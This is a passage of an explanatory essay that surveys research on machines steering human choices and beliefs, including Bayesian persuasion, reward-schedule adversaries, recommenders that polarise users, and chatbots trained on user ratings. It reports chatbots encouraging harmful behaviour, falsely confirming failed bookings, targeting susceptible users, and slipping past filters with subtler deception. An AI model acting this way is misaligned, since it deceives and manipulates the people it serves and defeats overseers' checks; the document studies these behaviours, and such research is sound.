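In the bar game, the machine steered people by changing what their actions led to. A machine can also leave the payoffs unchanged and control only what people find out about them. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, worked out how much a persuader can gain this way, without lying, from someone who reasons perfectly.

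Their example is a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge gets one point for each just verdict and none for an unjust one, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets one point for each conviction, just or not. He decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the experts, but the law requires him to report the full result.

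The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets the most convictions with a test that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant then has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

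The judge gains nothing from the test. She gets 70 of 100 verdicts right (30 convictions and 40 acquittals), as many as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence. But her 30 mistakes now send innocent people to prison instead of letting guilty people go free. A shopping site could do the same with a "recommended" badge by putting it on every product that suits the buyer and on three in seven of those that don't.

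The prosecutor's influence is limited because a rational person's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the belief they started with. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The highest possible conviction rate is therefore the prior probability of guilt divided by the certainty the judge demands, or 0.3/0.5 = 60%. If she demanded 90% certainty, the best test would get convictions in only 33% of cases, barely more than the full truth would. The prosecutor also relies on the judge switching from acquittal to conviction at a threshold. If she instead set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, and he wanted high fines, no test would raise the average fine. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that persuasion benefits the persuader whenever the person wouldn't already do what the persuader wants and a slight change in their beliefs wouldn't change their action. Evidence that makes the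 judge surer of innocence then doesn't hurt the prosecutor, because she was going to acquit anyway.

The prosecutor also has to know what the judge believes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops this assumption and considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. Most adaptive machines are in a similar position, since they observe what people do and have to infer what they believe. But people also learn by trial and error, and a machine that has observed enough people can exploit how they learn.

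### A hundred choices between two buttons

In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) proposed a simple task for measuring how far feedback can steer choices. A person chooses between two options 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward, but never whether the other option would have. Each option carries a reward in exactly 25 of the 100 trials. The designer decides which trials those are, and tries to get the person to pick one option, the target, as often as possible. Dan and Loewenstein compare the designer to a seminar organiser who knows which guest lecturers are interesting and has to spread them over the year to keep attendance up. The designer of a feed with a limited stock of good videos has much the same problem.

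A designer can have a lot of room to steer choices even when both options carry the same number of rewards, because a reward counts only if the person finds it. Suppose that over 100 trials someone picks the target 90% of the time in one half, perhaps because they have just won on it, and 50% of the time in the other half. They make 70 target choices and 30 others. A designer who can tell the two kinds of trial apart places all 50 rewards, 25 for each option, in the first kind. On average the person finds 22.5 of the target's rewards and 2.5 of the other option's. The target has then paid off 32% of the times they chose it and the other option 8%, so they have good reason to prefer the target.

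There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways of placing the rewards in advance, so Dan and Loewenstein searched for good ones by simulation. Their simulated person used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each option and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. This learner chose the target 55% of the time under the obvious schedule, which puts the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end. A schedule optimised for Q-learning raised this to 64%, and a neural network that placed rewards in response to each choice raised it to 70%. When they optimised for a different model of the chooser, the last two figures fell to 53% and 52%, below the obvious schedule's 55%, so a designer with a precise but wrong model can do worse than one who follows common sense.

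### Training an adversary on a simulated person

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, avoided having to choose a theory of human learning. They used a method with three stages:

1. They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one trial to the next, to predict people's choices. The data came from 484 people who had done the task with no adversary involved.
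2. They froze this network and used it as a simulated person. A second system, the adversary, practised against it by reinforcement learning and earned a point each time the simulated person chose the target.
3. They set the adversary on 157 new people, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The first network now followed each person's choices and passed its summary of their history to the adversary, which placed the next rewards.

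The adversary trained for hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have taken far too long with real people. With this method, it practises on a simulated person and doesn't have to interact with real people until it is fully trained. The simulated person can be built from records of ordinary use alone.

The new participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from two options with equal rewards. The adversary had reached 76.4% against the simulated person. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that this gap may be due to differences between the two groups of participants. They also identify a weakness in the method: an adversary can push people into situations that were rare in the original data, where the network predicts badly. They kept the network very small, with ten units in this task, to limit this problem.

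In simulated runs, the adversary first rewarded the target option continuously, then only occasionally once the person had settled on it, which saved rewards for later. It used up the other option's rewards on trials when the person was likely to choose the target. If the person switched away, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try of the other option, and the adversary learned to place that option's reward on the next trial, when they were likely to be back on the target.

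These tactics are specific to how people learn. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested the human-trained adversary on Q-learners, it got only 55.2%, and an adversary trained on Q-learners got 58.1% against the simulated person. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) also questions simple models in which a few running totals summarise everything a person has experienced. The machine in the bar game needed no model of the person, but a machine that can only assign a hundred yes-or-no rewards has much less room to experiment.

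### Inducing mistakes and winning trust

The same method also worked when the adversary had no rewards to control. In the second task, people pressed the space bar when they saw a common "go" symbol and held back when they saw a rare "no-go" symbol, which appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary, trained on a network fitted to the responses of 770 people, could change only the order of the symbols and could not see how the person was responding. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, 23% more than the 9.5 made by people who saw a random order. The adversary shifted no-go symbols towards the end, when people slip more often, but kept them far enough apart that people were not on alert for them. The comparison excludes everyone who made 32 or more errors, so it gives little evidence about the least attentive people.

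The third task is relevant to whether people fall for a machine that is generous first and exploitative later, as the simple learners in Deng and colleagues' game did. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units, worth one cent each, and could pass any number of them to a trustee played by the machine. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor passed on, and the trustee returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the simulated investor to data from 232 people whose trustee had repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment.

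They then trained two adversaries. One was rewarded for the money it kept, and played against 209 people. It repaid a lot at first, up to 75% even when the investment was small, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random trustee. But a trustee that repaid little from the start might also have earned more than the random one, so we can't tell how much the early high repayments added to its earnings.

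The other adversary, which played against 155 people, lost points for any gap between the two players' total earnings. The gap was significantly smaller than with either the random or the selfish trustee. This machine also had to influence people, because an equal split isn't always possible. If the investor passes on $x$ units, the two earn the same in that round only if the trustee returns $2x-10$, which is negative when $x$ is below 5. With an equal split, each player ends up with 15 units at an investment of 5 and 30 units at an investment of 20. The machine therefore repaid generously in early rounds to draw out larger investments, and later matched its repayments to what people put in. Early on it behaved much like the selfish machine, so an investor couldn't have told the two apart from the first few repayments.

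Later work has reused this approach in group discussions. *Learning to Lie* (2025) describes an adversarial AI teammate that uses a learned model of the team to predict how much influence its teammates will give it. In each round, it decides whether telling the truth or lying will serve its goal better in the long run.

### One competition, two winners

Dan and Loewenstein had described their task to announce a contest, the Choice Engineering Competition. Entrants could use a quantitative model of choice or a psychological hunch to design either a static schedule, fixed in advance, or a dynamic one that responded to each choice. The organisers planned to judge the two tracks separately. On Mechanical Turk, 3,521 participants each faced one entry and earned 40 cents plus one cent per reward. In 2025 *Nature Communications* published two papers on the results, each emphasising a different winner.

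*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a dynamic entry called RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), which gives people a pattern of rewards to work out. It was based on a hunch. Two of the researchers had tested schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic. In RaCaS, every second click on the target is rewarded at first, then every third, every fourth and every fifth, before the schedule returns to every fourth and every third. If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops until they commit to the target again. The other option's rewards appear only on trials when the target also has one, or in a batch at the end.

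The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time, a higher rate than for any other entry in either track. The rates for two slightly different versions were 70.4% and 69.2%, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Under RaCaS, people found about 25.4 rewards on average, statistically indistinguishable from the 25 expected from random clicking. Those who split their choices fairly evenly (40 to 60% on the target) found 28, and the rest found 24.6. This is a correlation, and the schedule itself produces part of it, because leftover rewards pile up on the neglected option near the end and people who stick to the pattern miss them.

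Shani-Narkiss and colleagues think people value regularity for its own sake, though they acknowledge that they can't separate this from a sense of control or a dislike of uncertainty. A simpler explanation is that RaCaS hides the other option's rewards, so the target gave participants more reward per try in their experience. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which was not designed around patterns, reached the same 70% by hiding rewards in much the same way. Regularity may add to the effect, but showing that would require comparing two schedules that hide rewards equally well, only one of which has a pattern.

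In the other paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, the organisers Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude that quantitative models are the most successful way to shape behaviour in this task. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule relied on CATIE, a model that combines several habits, including inertia, following trends and exploring. This schedule beat those based on Q-learning and on intuition alone.

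Both papers can be right, because they seem to compare different things. The organisers' claim fits the static track, while RaCaS was entered in the dynamic track, where a designer has an extra advantage. The table lists the figures, with the static winner's estimated from its reported gap to RaCaS.

| Schedule | Based on | Responds to choices? | Tested on | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's rewards first | Intuition | No | Simulated Q-learner | 55% |
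| Optimised for Q-learning | Model | No | Simulated Q-learner | 64% |
| Optimised for Q-learning | Model | Yes | Simulated Q-learner | 70% |
| Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' best static entry | Intuition | No | People | about 64% |
| Winner of the static track | Model | No | People | about 65% |
| RaCaS | Intuition | Yes | People | 69.8% |
| Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary | Neural network | Yes | People | 70% |

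Responding to each choice seems to add about five or six points, both in simulation and with people. The difference between schedules designed with models and those designed by intuition is much smaller. *Behind RaCaS*, published on Springer Nature Communities, reports that the RaCaS team's own intuitive static entry did not score significantly below the static winner. Models may still beat typical intuition, which would make this result consistent with the organisers' conclusion. Among dynamic schedules, the best intuitive one and Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary scored about the same, although nobody has tested them in the same experiment. Intuition has therefore done about as well as models so far, but it required skilled designers who tested their ideas on colleagues, whereas the neural-network method needs only choice data and a target.

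In the 2019 simulations, a schedule built for CATIE barely influenced a Q-learner's choices. CATIE's success on people is further evidence that they don't learn much like Q-learners, as the poor transfer between Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries had already suggested.

### Why ordinary nudges look so much weaker

In 2022, a meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges, such as default options, from 212 publications and found an average Cohen's *d* of 0.43. (Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation among individuals.) But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed the data by averaging over several models of how negative or imprecise results go missing. The estimate fell to 0.04, with a 95% credible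 interval from 0 to 0.14. Using only the most precise estimate from each study gave 0.11.

Some nudges may still work even if the average effect is near zero. Maier and colleagues found real variation in nearly every category, and the evidence was undecided for changes to the structure of a choice. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected to averaging such different interventions, and Maier's team agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the variation is an important issue. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If most nudges do little and a few do a lot, the data would look the same even if few failures were missing from the published record. The paper's estimate for the positive results alone is 0.37, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60.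 Because this estimate excludes nudges that backfired, it can't be used to predict the effect of a new one. The sceptical result has held up in at least one field. After a similar correction, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

RaCaS, by contrast, had an effect of *d* = 1.16. Publication bias is an unlikely explanation, because the organisers announced the rules beforehand and the published data include the losing entries. But this figure isn't on the same scale as the one for nudges, because averaging 100 choices per person removes much of the noise, which makes any standardised effect larger. On a single either-or decision, a shift from 50% to 69.8% would be a *d* of about 0.4. This is still well above the corrected average for nudges, but the gap is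 much smaller.

The remaining gap is easier to explain, because a typical nudge acts on a decision once, and the person already has habits, opinions and other sources of information. In the two-button task, people start with no preference between the buttons, and the machine acts a hundred times, adapts to each person and controls all the evidence they get about the options. A feed or shopping site probably falls between the two, since it acts often and adapts, but its users can also turn to friends and competing apps.

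The stakes were also tiny. Under RaCaS, the difference between the evenly split participants and the others was 3.4 cents, which gave people little reason to think carefully about their choices. Higher stakes might lead people to explore more and find the hidden rewards, or to stick more closely to the option that seems to work. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call their result a lower bound on what RaCaS could do, because they chose many of its settings arbitrarily. This is plausible within the task, but it is little guide to settings where people can check what they are missing. The participants could not check, although an auditor with a log of the uncollected rewards could have spotted the pattern.

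The sessions were also short, at a hundred trials. RaCaS's influence on choices grew through most of the session, and nobody knows whether it would have kept growing over weeks or worn off as people got bored or suspicious. The experiments didn't test whether people still favoured the target in a new task once the machine had stopped placing the rewards.

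## Why would a system trained to satisfy people learn to change them?

The machines in the two-button task learned to influence people because they earned points for getting them to press a particular button. A system can also learn to influence people when designers reward it only for satisfying them, because it can raise its satisfaction score either by giving people more of what they want or by getting them to want something that is easier to supply.

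### When the person's standards can change

The usual mathematical model of a learning machine, the Markov decision process, assumes that people's standards stay the same. At each step, the world is in some state $s$, the machine takes an action $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. The machine then receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$, where the function $R$ never changes. Its task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of $H$ steps.

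Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this model to people who change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process is a list of five things:

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

$S$ and $A$ are the possible states and actions, as before. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person rates an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the world's next state and the person's next cognitive state, so an action can change either.

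A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it has the highest expected total reward when $R_\theta$ scores every step. The process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ the person could reach. In that case, "do what the person wants" doesn't determine which policy the machine should follow, even if the machine knows all of the person's reward functions perfectly.

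Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. His ratings depend on which state he is in:

| | System leaves Bob alone | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

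By natural Bob's standards, the system should never show him conspiracies, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, but by conspiracy-theorist Bob's standards, it should always show them. The right policy therefore depends on whose ratings count, which the designers have to decide.

One option is to score each step by the person's standards at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective:

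$$U_{RT}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

A recommender that earns a point per click and plans ahead does roughly this, because each click comes from the user as they are when they click. If Bob starts in his natural state, the totals are as follows:

| Horizon (steps) | Never show conspiracies | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
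| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The system loses 110 points on the first step by changing Bob, because it gets −100 instead of 10. It then gains 90 extra points on every later step, so with a horizon of three or more steps, the best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. Changing Bob is not part of the objective, and the system could find this policy by trial and error without a model of him, much as the machine in the bar game found its slope.

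Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of standards, where the machine's actions have predictable effects and a change from one set to the other is permanent. If the machine can earn a higher long-run average reward after changing the person's standards than it could by leaving them alone, every optimal policy changes them once the horizon is long enough.

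Bob ends up satisfied, but that justifies the real-time objective only if a rating of 100 from one Bob can make up for a rating of −100 from the other, an assumption that philosophers and economists dispute. Natural Bob could object more strongly by rating his first conspiracy video at −1,000. The system would then gain from changing him only if its horizon were 13 steps or more. But whatever fixed rating he gives, a long enough horizon would still make changing him worthwhile, and the other Bob could raise his own ratings in response.

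The rewards alone don't show that the influence is bad, either. Carroll and colleagues use the same rewards for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she is energised she is glad of the nudges. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so an objective written only in terms of these rewards can't be used to distinguish them.

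### Scoring by the person's first preferences

If the trouble comes from letting the changed person do the scoring, an obvious remedy is to keep using the preferences they started with. This is the initial reward objective:

$$U_{IR}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

It resembles a common training method in which developers first train a model of what a person wants, then train the machine to maximise the score that model gives it.

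The remedy works for natural Bob, because leaving him alone scores 10 at every step and showing him conspiracies scores −100. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to show him conspiracies for ever. If he loses interest, the system will draw him back in, because it still scores its actions by his old preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because he will keep asking for conspiracies as long as the system keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

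The objective can also push people away from their initial state. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A machine that serves his initial ambition encourages him to write, and keeps doing so after he becomes miserable. The six other objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare also fail in some cases, either because they reward unwanted influence or because they rule out almost every action the machine could take.

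### A recommender that polarises first

Bob's system has an optimal policy that changes him, but a real learning algorithm might never find that policy. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether an algorithm would find such a policy using only its past recommendations and the clicks they received.

They define user tampering in two stages. Tampering is learnable if recommendations can change a user's interests in a way that raises the system's later reward. A system exploits tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations did not affect people's interests. This distinguishes a system that only has an incentive to influence people from one that acts on it.

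Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point per click. There were five kinds of user. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicked on left-wing items 40% of the time and on the others 10% of the time. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user saw an item from the opposite side, their chance of clicking on their own side's content was multiplied by a random factor that averaged more than 1, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this much simplified rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

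Suppose the factor is always 1.1. If the system shows the strong left user one right-wing item, it loses an average of 0.3 clicks, because the user clicks on that item 10% of the time, compared with 40% for a left-wing one. But the user's chance of clicking on each later left-wing item rises from 40% to 44%, so the system gains clicks overall if at least eight more recommendations follow. Thirty left-wing items in a row would get 12 clicks on average, while seven right-wing items followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18.

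The recommender learned a strategy of this kind using Q-learning, the same family of algorithms that simulated a person in the two-button task. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tried centrist and partisan items to find out which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed partisan users content from the opposing side, although they rarely clicked on it. In the second half, it showed them content from their own side, which they now clicked on more often. It used the same three phases on new partisan users whose click rates had not occurred in training. It mostly recommended centrist content to centrists, whom the simulation did not allow it to polarise.

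Kasirzadeh and Evans also built a crude comparison policy, which recommended at random for the first ten items and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It scored about as well as the learning algorithm. They find this worrying because the algorithm repeatedly settled on deliberate polarisation even though a less manipulative policy was nearly as good. But the comparison policy also showed partisan users about three opposing items by chance, so it gained from polarisation too. The similar scores therefore don't show how much a recommender would lose by avoiding polarisation altogether.

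The simulation shows that a standard algorithm, using only click data, can discover a way of changing people that increases its reward. It can't show that recommenders polarise real users, because the researchers wrote the rule that makes the simulated users polarise. They also chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy. Large recommenders use neural networks, which have no such guarantee and might not find the strategy.

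### Chatbots trained on thumbs up and thumbs down

Feedback from a chatbot's users costs its developer nothing, unlike ratings from paid annotators, and it reflects what each user likes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when developers train on it. They used simulated users and repeated four steps:

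1. The chatbot held a batch of conversations of one or two turns. It started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to be safe.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Training made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second group less likely.

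The conversations began from about 130,000 machine-written openings in four settings. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling or drinking and gave it high ratings if it encouraged the behaviour. The chatbot learned to do so within a few rounds of training. One user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

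In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to buy a ticket and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, to question whether they really wanted to go, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened. In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme. The same kinds of behaviour emerged when the researchers trained three Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model.

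The remaining setting is closest to Bob's. Users asked whether they should try something risky for the first time, such as smoking or online gambling. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. It was changing what users did in one turn to get a better rating in the next. Williams and colleagues admit that rewarding harmful choices in this way is unrealistic.

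The paper calls this behaviour "feedback gaming" because the chatbot mostly exploits weaknesses that users already have. Permanently changing someone's values would be a deeper kind of influence, which can't be tested in conversations of one or two turns.

### Finding the susceptible 2%

Most people who ask a therapy chatbot for help with gambling presumably don't want it to encourage them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore ran the therapy setting again with only some users who were susceptible, meaning that they rewarded such encouragement. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, which described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

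A made-up example shows how such targeting gets higher ratings. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. A chatbot that is honest with everyone averages 7.92, one that encourages everyone averages 2.14, and one that encourages only the susceptible users averages 8.02. Targeting raises the average by only 0.1 compared with honesty for everyone, so a developer watching the overall rating would hardly notice.

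Further experiments, in which half of the users were susceptible, tested what the chatbot needed in order to tell them apart:

| How the two groups differed | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| Clear hints in the user's message, with no profile | Harmful replies to susceptible users, sooner than with the original profiles |
| Faint hints in the user's message | Difficulty telling users apart after one turn, but no trouble with two |
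| Identical openings, so that only later messages differed | Harmful behaviour in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with others |
| Favourite colour in the profile (red for susceptible users, blue for others) | Harmful replies to susceptible users, sooner than with the original profiles |

The colour result shows that the cue can be unrelated to vulnerability, as long as it predicts the rating. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling a user gullible may even have slowed learning by making the safety-trained model more careful.

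The figures of 75% and 20% probably wouldn't carry over to a population in which susceptible users are rare. With the made-up ratings above, encouragement earns a higher rating on average only if the user is at least 55% likely to be susceptible. If half of users are susceptible, a slight hint is enough to reach that threshold. If only 2% are, the hint would have to be about 59 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. The profiles in the 2% experiment gave a signal that clear. A real chatbot with a long memory of its users might have one too, but the experiments don't show how often.

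### What the attempted fixes did

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round, but the therapy chatbot remained almost as harmful even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. It scored better on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the problem harder to see. These tests were already poor at detecting the harm, often showing no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original.

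They then had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognise as deception. This happened even though the filter had access to the error messages and instructions to treat hiding them as deceptive.

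In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the blatant cases, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. This is probably because training kept the highest-rated conversations that passed the filter. If susceptible users give higher ratings to replies that encourage them more, this procedure selects the most encouraging replies that can pass the filter.

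The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it seldom led the model to withhold that advice. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches an answer, so this is weak evidence about intent. But it suggests that a reviewer who looks for openly hostile reasoning could miss the problem.

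### What simulated users leave out

All the ratings came from language models told to play a certain kind of user. Dezfouli and colleagues, by contrast, based their simulated investors and button-pressers on human data, then tested their adversaries on real people. In the chatbot study, some of the harmful replies may exploit quirks of the rating model, which in three of the four settings was the same Llama model that the chatbot started from. The simulation also can't show how many real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, or whether they would still do so a week later.

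Williams and colleagues argue that the exact number matters little if 2% is enough. This is a good reply to the objection that most users are sensible, but it still assumes that some real users consistently give such ratings and that the chatbot can recognise them. Williams and colleagues considered an experiment on real users too costly and ethically doubtful. They instead cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can teach a model to convince human evaluators that its wrong answers are right.

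### Do real systems look far enough ahead?

Many deployed systems don't plan ahead. A recommender may only predict the next click, and chatbot training often scores one reply at a time. If Bob's system looked only one step ahead, it would leave him alone, since conspiracies would score −100. Even a system that does look ahead has difficulty learning long-term effects. To learn that a video in March led to more clicks in June, it has to separate that video's effect from the effects of thousands of others and from changes that would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues tried training chatbots on conversations of up to ten turns, but the training was so unstable that the chatbots became no more harmful than they had with one or two.

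This is a strong objection to the idea that today's feeds reshape their users through long campaigns. It doesn't apply to influence that is rewarded immediately. A system needs no foresight to produce the false booking confirmation or clickbait, which can get a click now even if it later reduces the user's trust.

A short-sighted system can also acquire long-term strategies from the process that selects it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this in small simulations in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. The shift in the title is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive. A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning to predict better, by making its users more predictable, or by driving away those who are hard to predict. The incentive to change or replace users is hidden if the learning method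 would never lead the system to pursue it, however long it trained. Changing the method can reveal the incentive.

They tested this with an agent that repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by half a point and raises its reward at the next step by a full point, much as Bob's first conspiracy video lowers the system's score before raising it. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. They set the agent to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

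They then added population-based training, a common way of tuning machine-learning systems. Many agents train side by side, and at regular intervals copies of the best-performing 20% replace the worst 20%. The agents often learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate were receiving the benefits of their earlier cooperation when selection took place, so they scored higher and were copied. Selection therefore favoured actions with later benefits, even though each agent's own learning ignored those benefits. Even without selection, setting an algorithm to ignore future rewards did not always prevent cooperation. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent with that setting kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so its learning rule credited the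 reward from earlier cooperation to its current cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed. Users became more interested in whatever topic the feed put at the top, and they came back more or less often depending on how much they liked it. The feed's only task was to predict their clicks. Over 20 trials, a population of 20 recommenders under selection became accurate faster than recommenders without it, but also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. At equal accuracy, selection increased these shifts when recommenders were more than 60% accurate and reduced them below that level. The researchers had built some drift into the simulation, so the evidence for their claim is the extra drift that selection caused.

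Companies also select among versions of their products, usually with A/B tests. Suppose two versions of Bob's system both look only one step ahead, but one wrongly predicts that he will enjoy conspiracies. In a one-day test, with one step per day, that version scores −100 against the other's 10, and the company drops it. In a two-week test, it scores 1,200 against 140, and the company keeps it, even though nobody intended to change Bob and neither version planned to. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, suggest that developers could quickly make chatbots more persuasive with data such as click-through rates, which marketers use to choose slogans.

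It is unclear how strong this effect is in practice. Selection can only favour differences that already exist between versions, and a company that compares two or three versions at a time will come across fewer that happen to influence users in harmful ways than if it compared a large population. The test also has to run long enough for the change in users to improve a version's results, and the same users have to stay with the same version. A company could therefore weaken the effect by moving people between versions during a test, so that no version benefits from the changes it has caused. When Krueger and colleagues did the equivalent in their simulations, cooperation in the simple game fell to nearly the level seen without selection, but the method did not work in the simulated news feed.

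## Do recommender feeds move people away from what they want?

Critics of recommender feeds often claim both that feeds show people things they would not choose on reflection and that feeds change people's opinions and wants. Either claim can be true without the other. Ana's feed may keep her up late watching clips of arguments, which she regrets the next morning, without changing her tastes or opinions. A feed that shows her exactly what she asks for may still change what she wants over the next year. Researchers can check whether a feed matches its users' wishes by asking them about the posts it shows. To find out whether the feed changes its users, researchers have to give different people different feeds and compare their opinions and wants later.

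### When more engagement means less welfare

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) considers how a platform that sincerely wants to make its users happy could fail. It compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from how many chips the guest ate.

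In their model, each user consists of two decision-makers. System 2 is thoughtful, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. The user views one item after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is still interested.
- $W$ is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
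- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- $p$ is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

The expected number of items viewed, $T$, and the user's expected welfare, $S$, are then

$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

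In each formula, the first term covers the items the user views while still interested. The second covers the items they view after losing interest, each of which gives them nothing and subtracts $W$.

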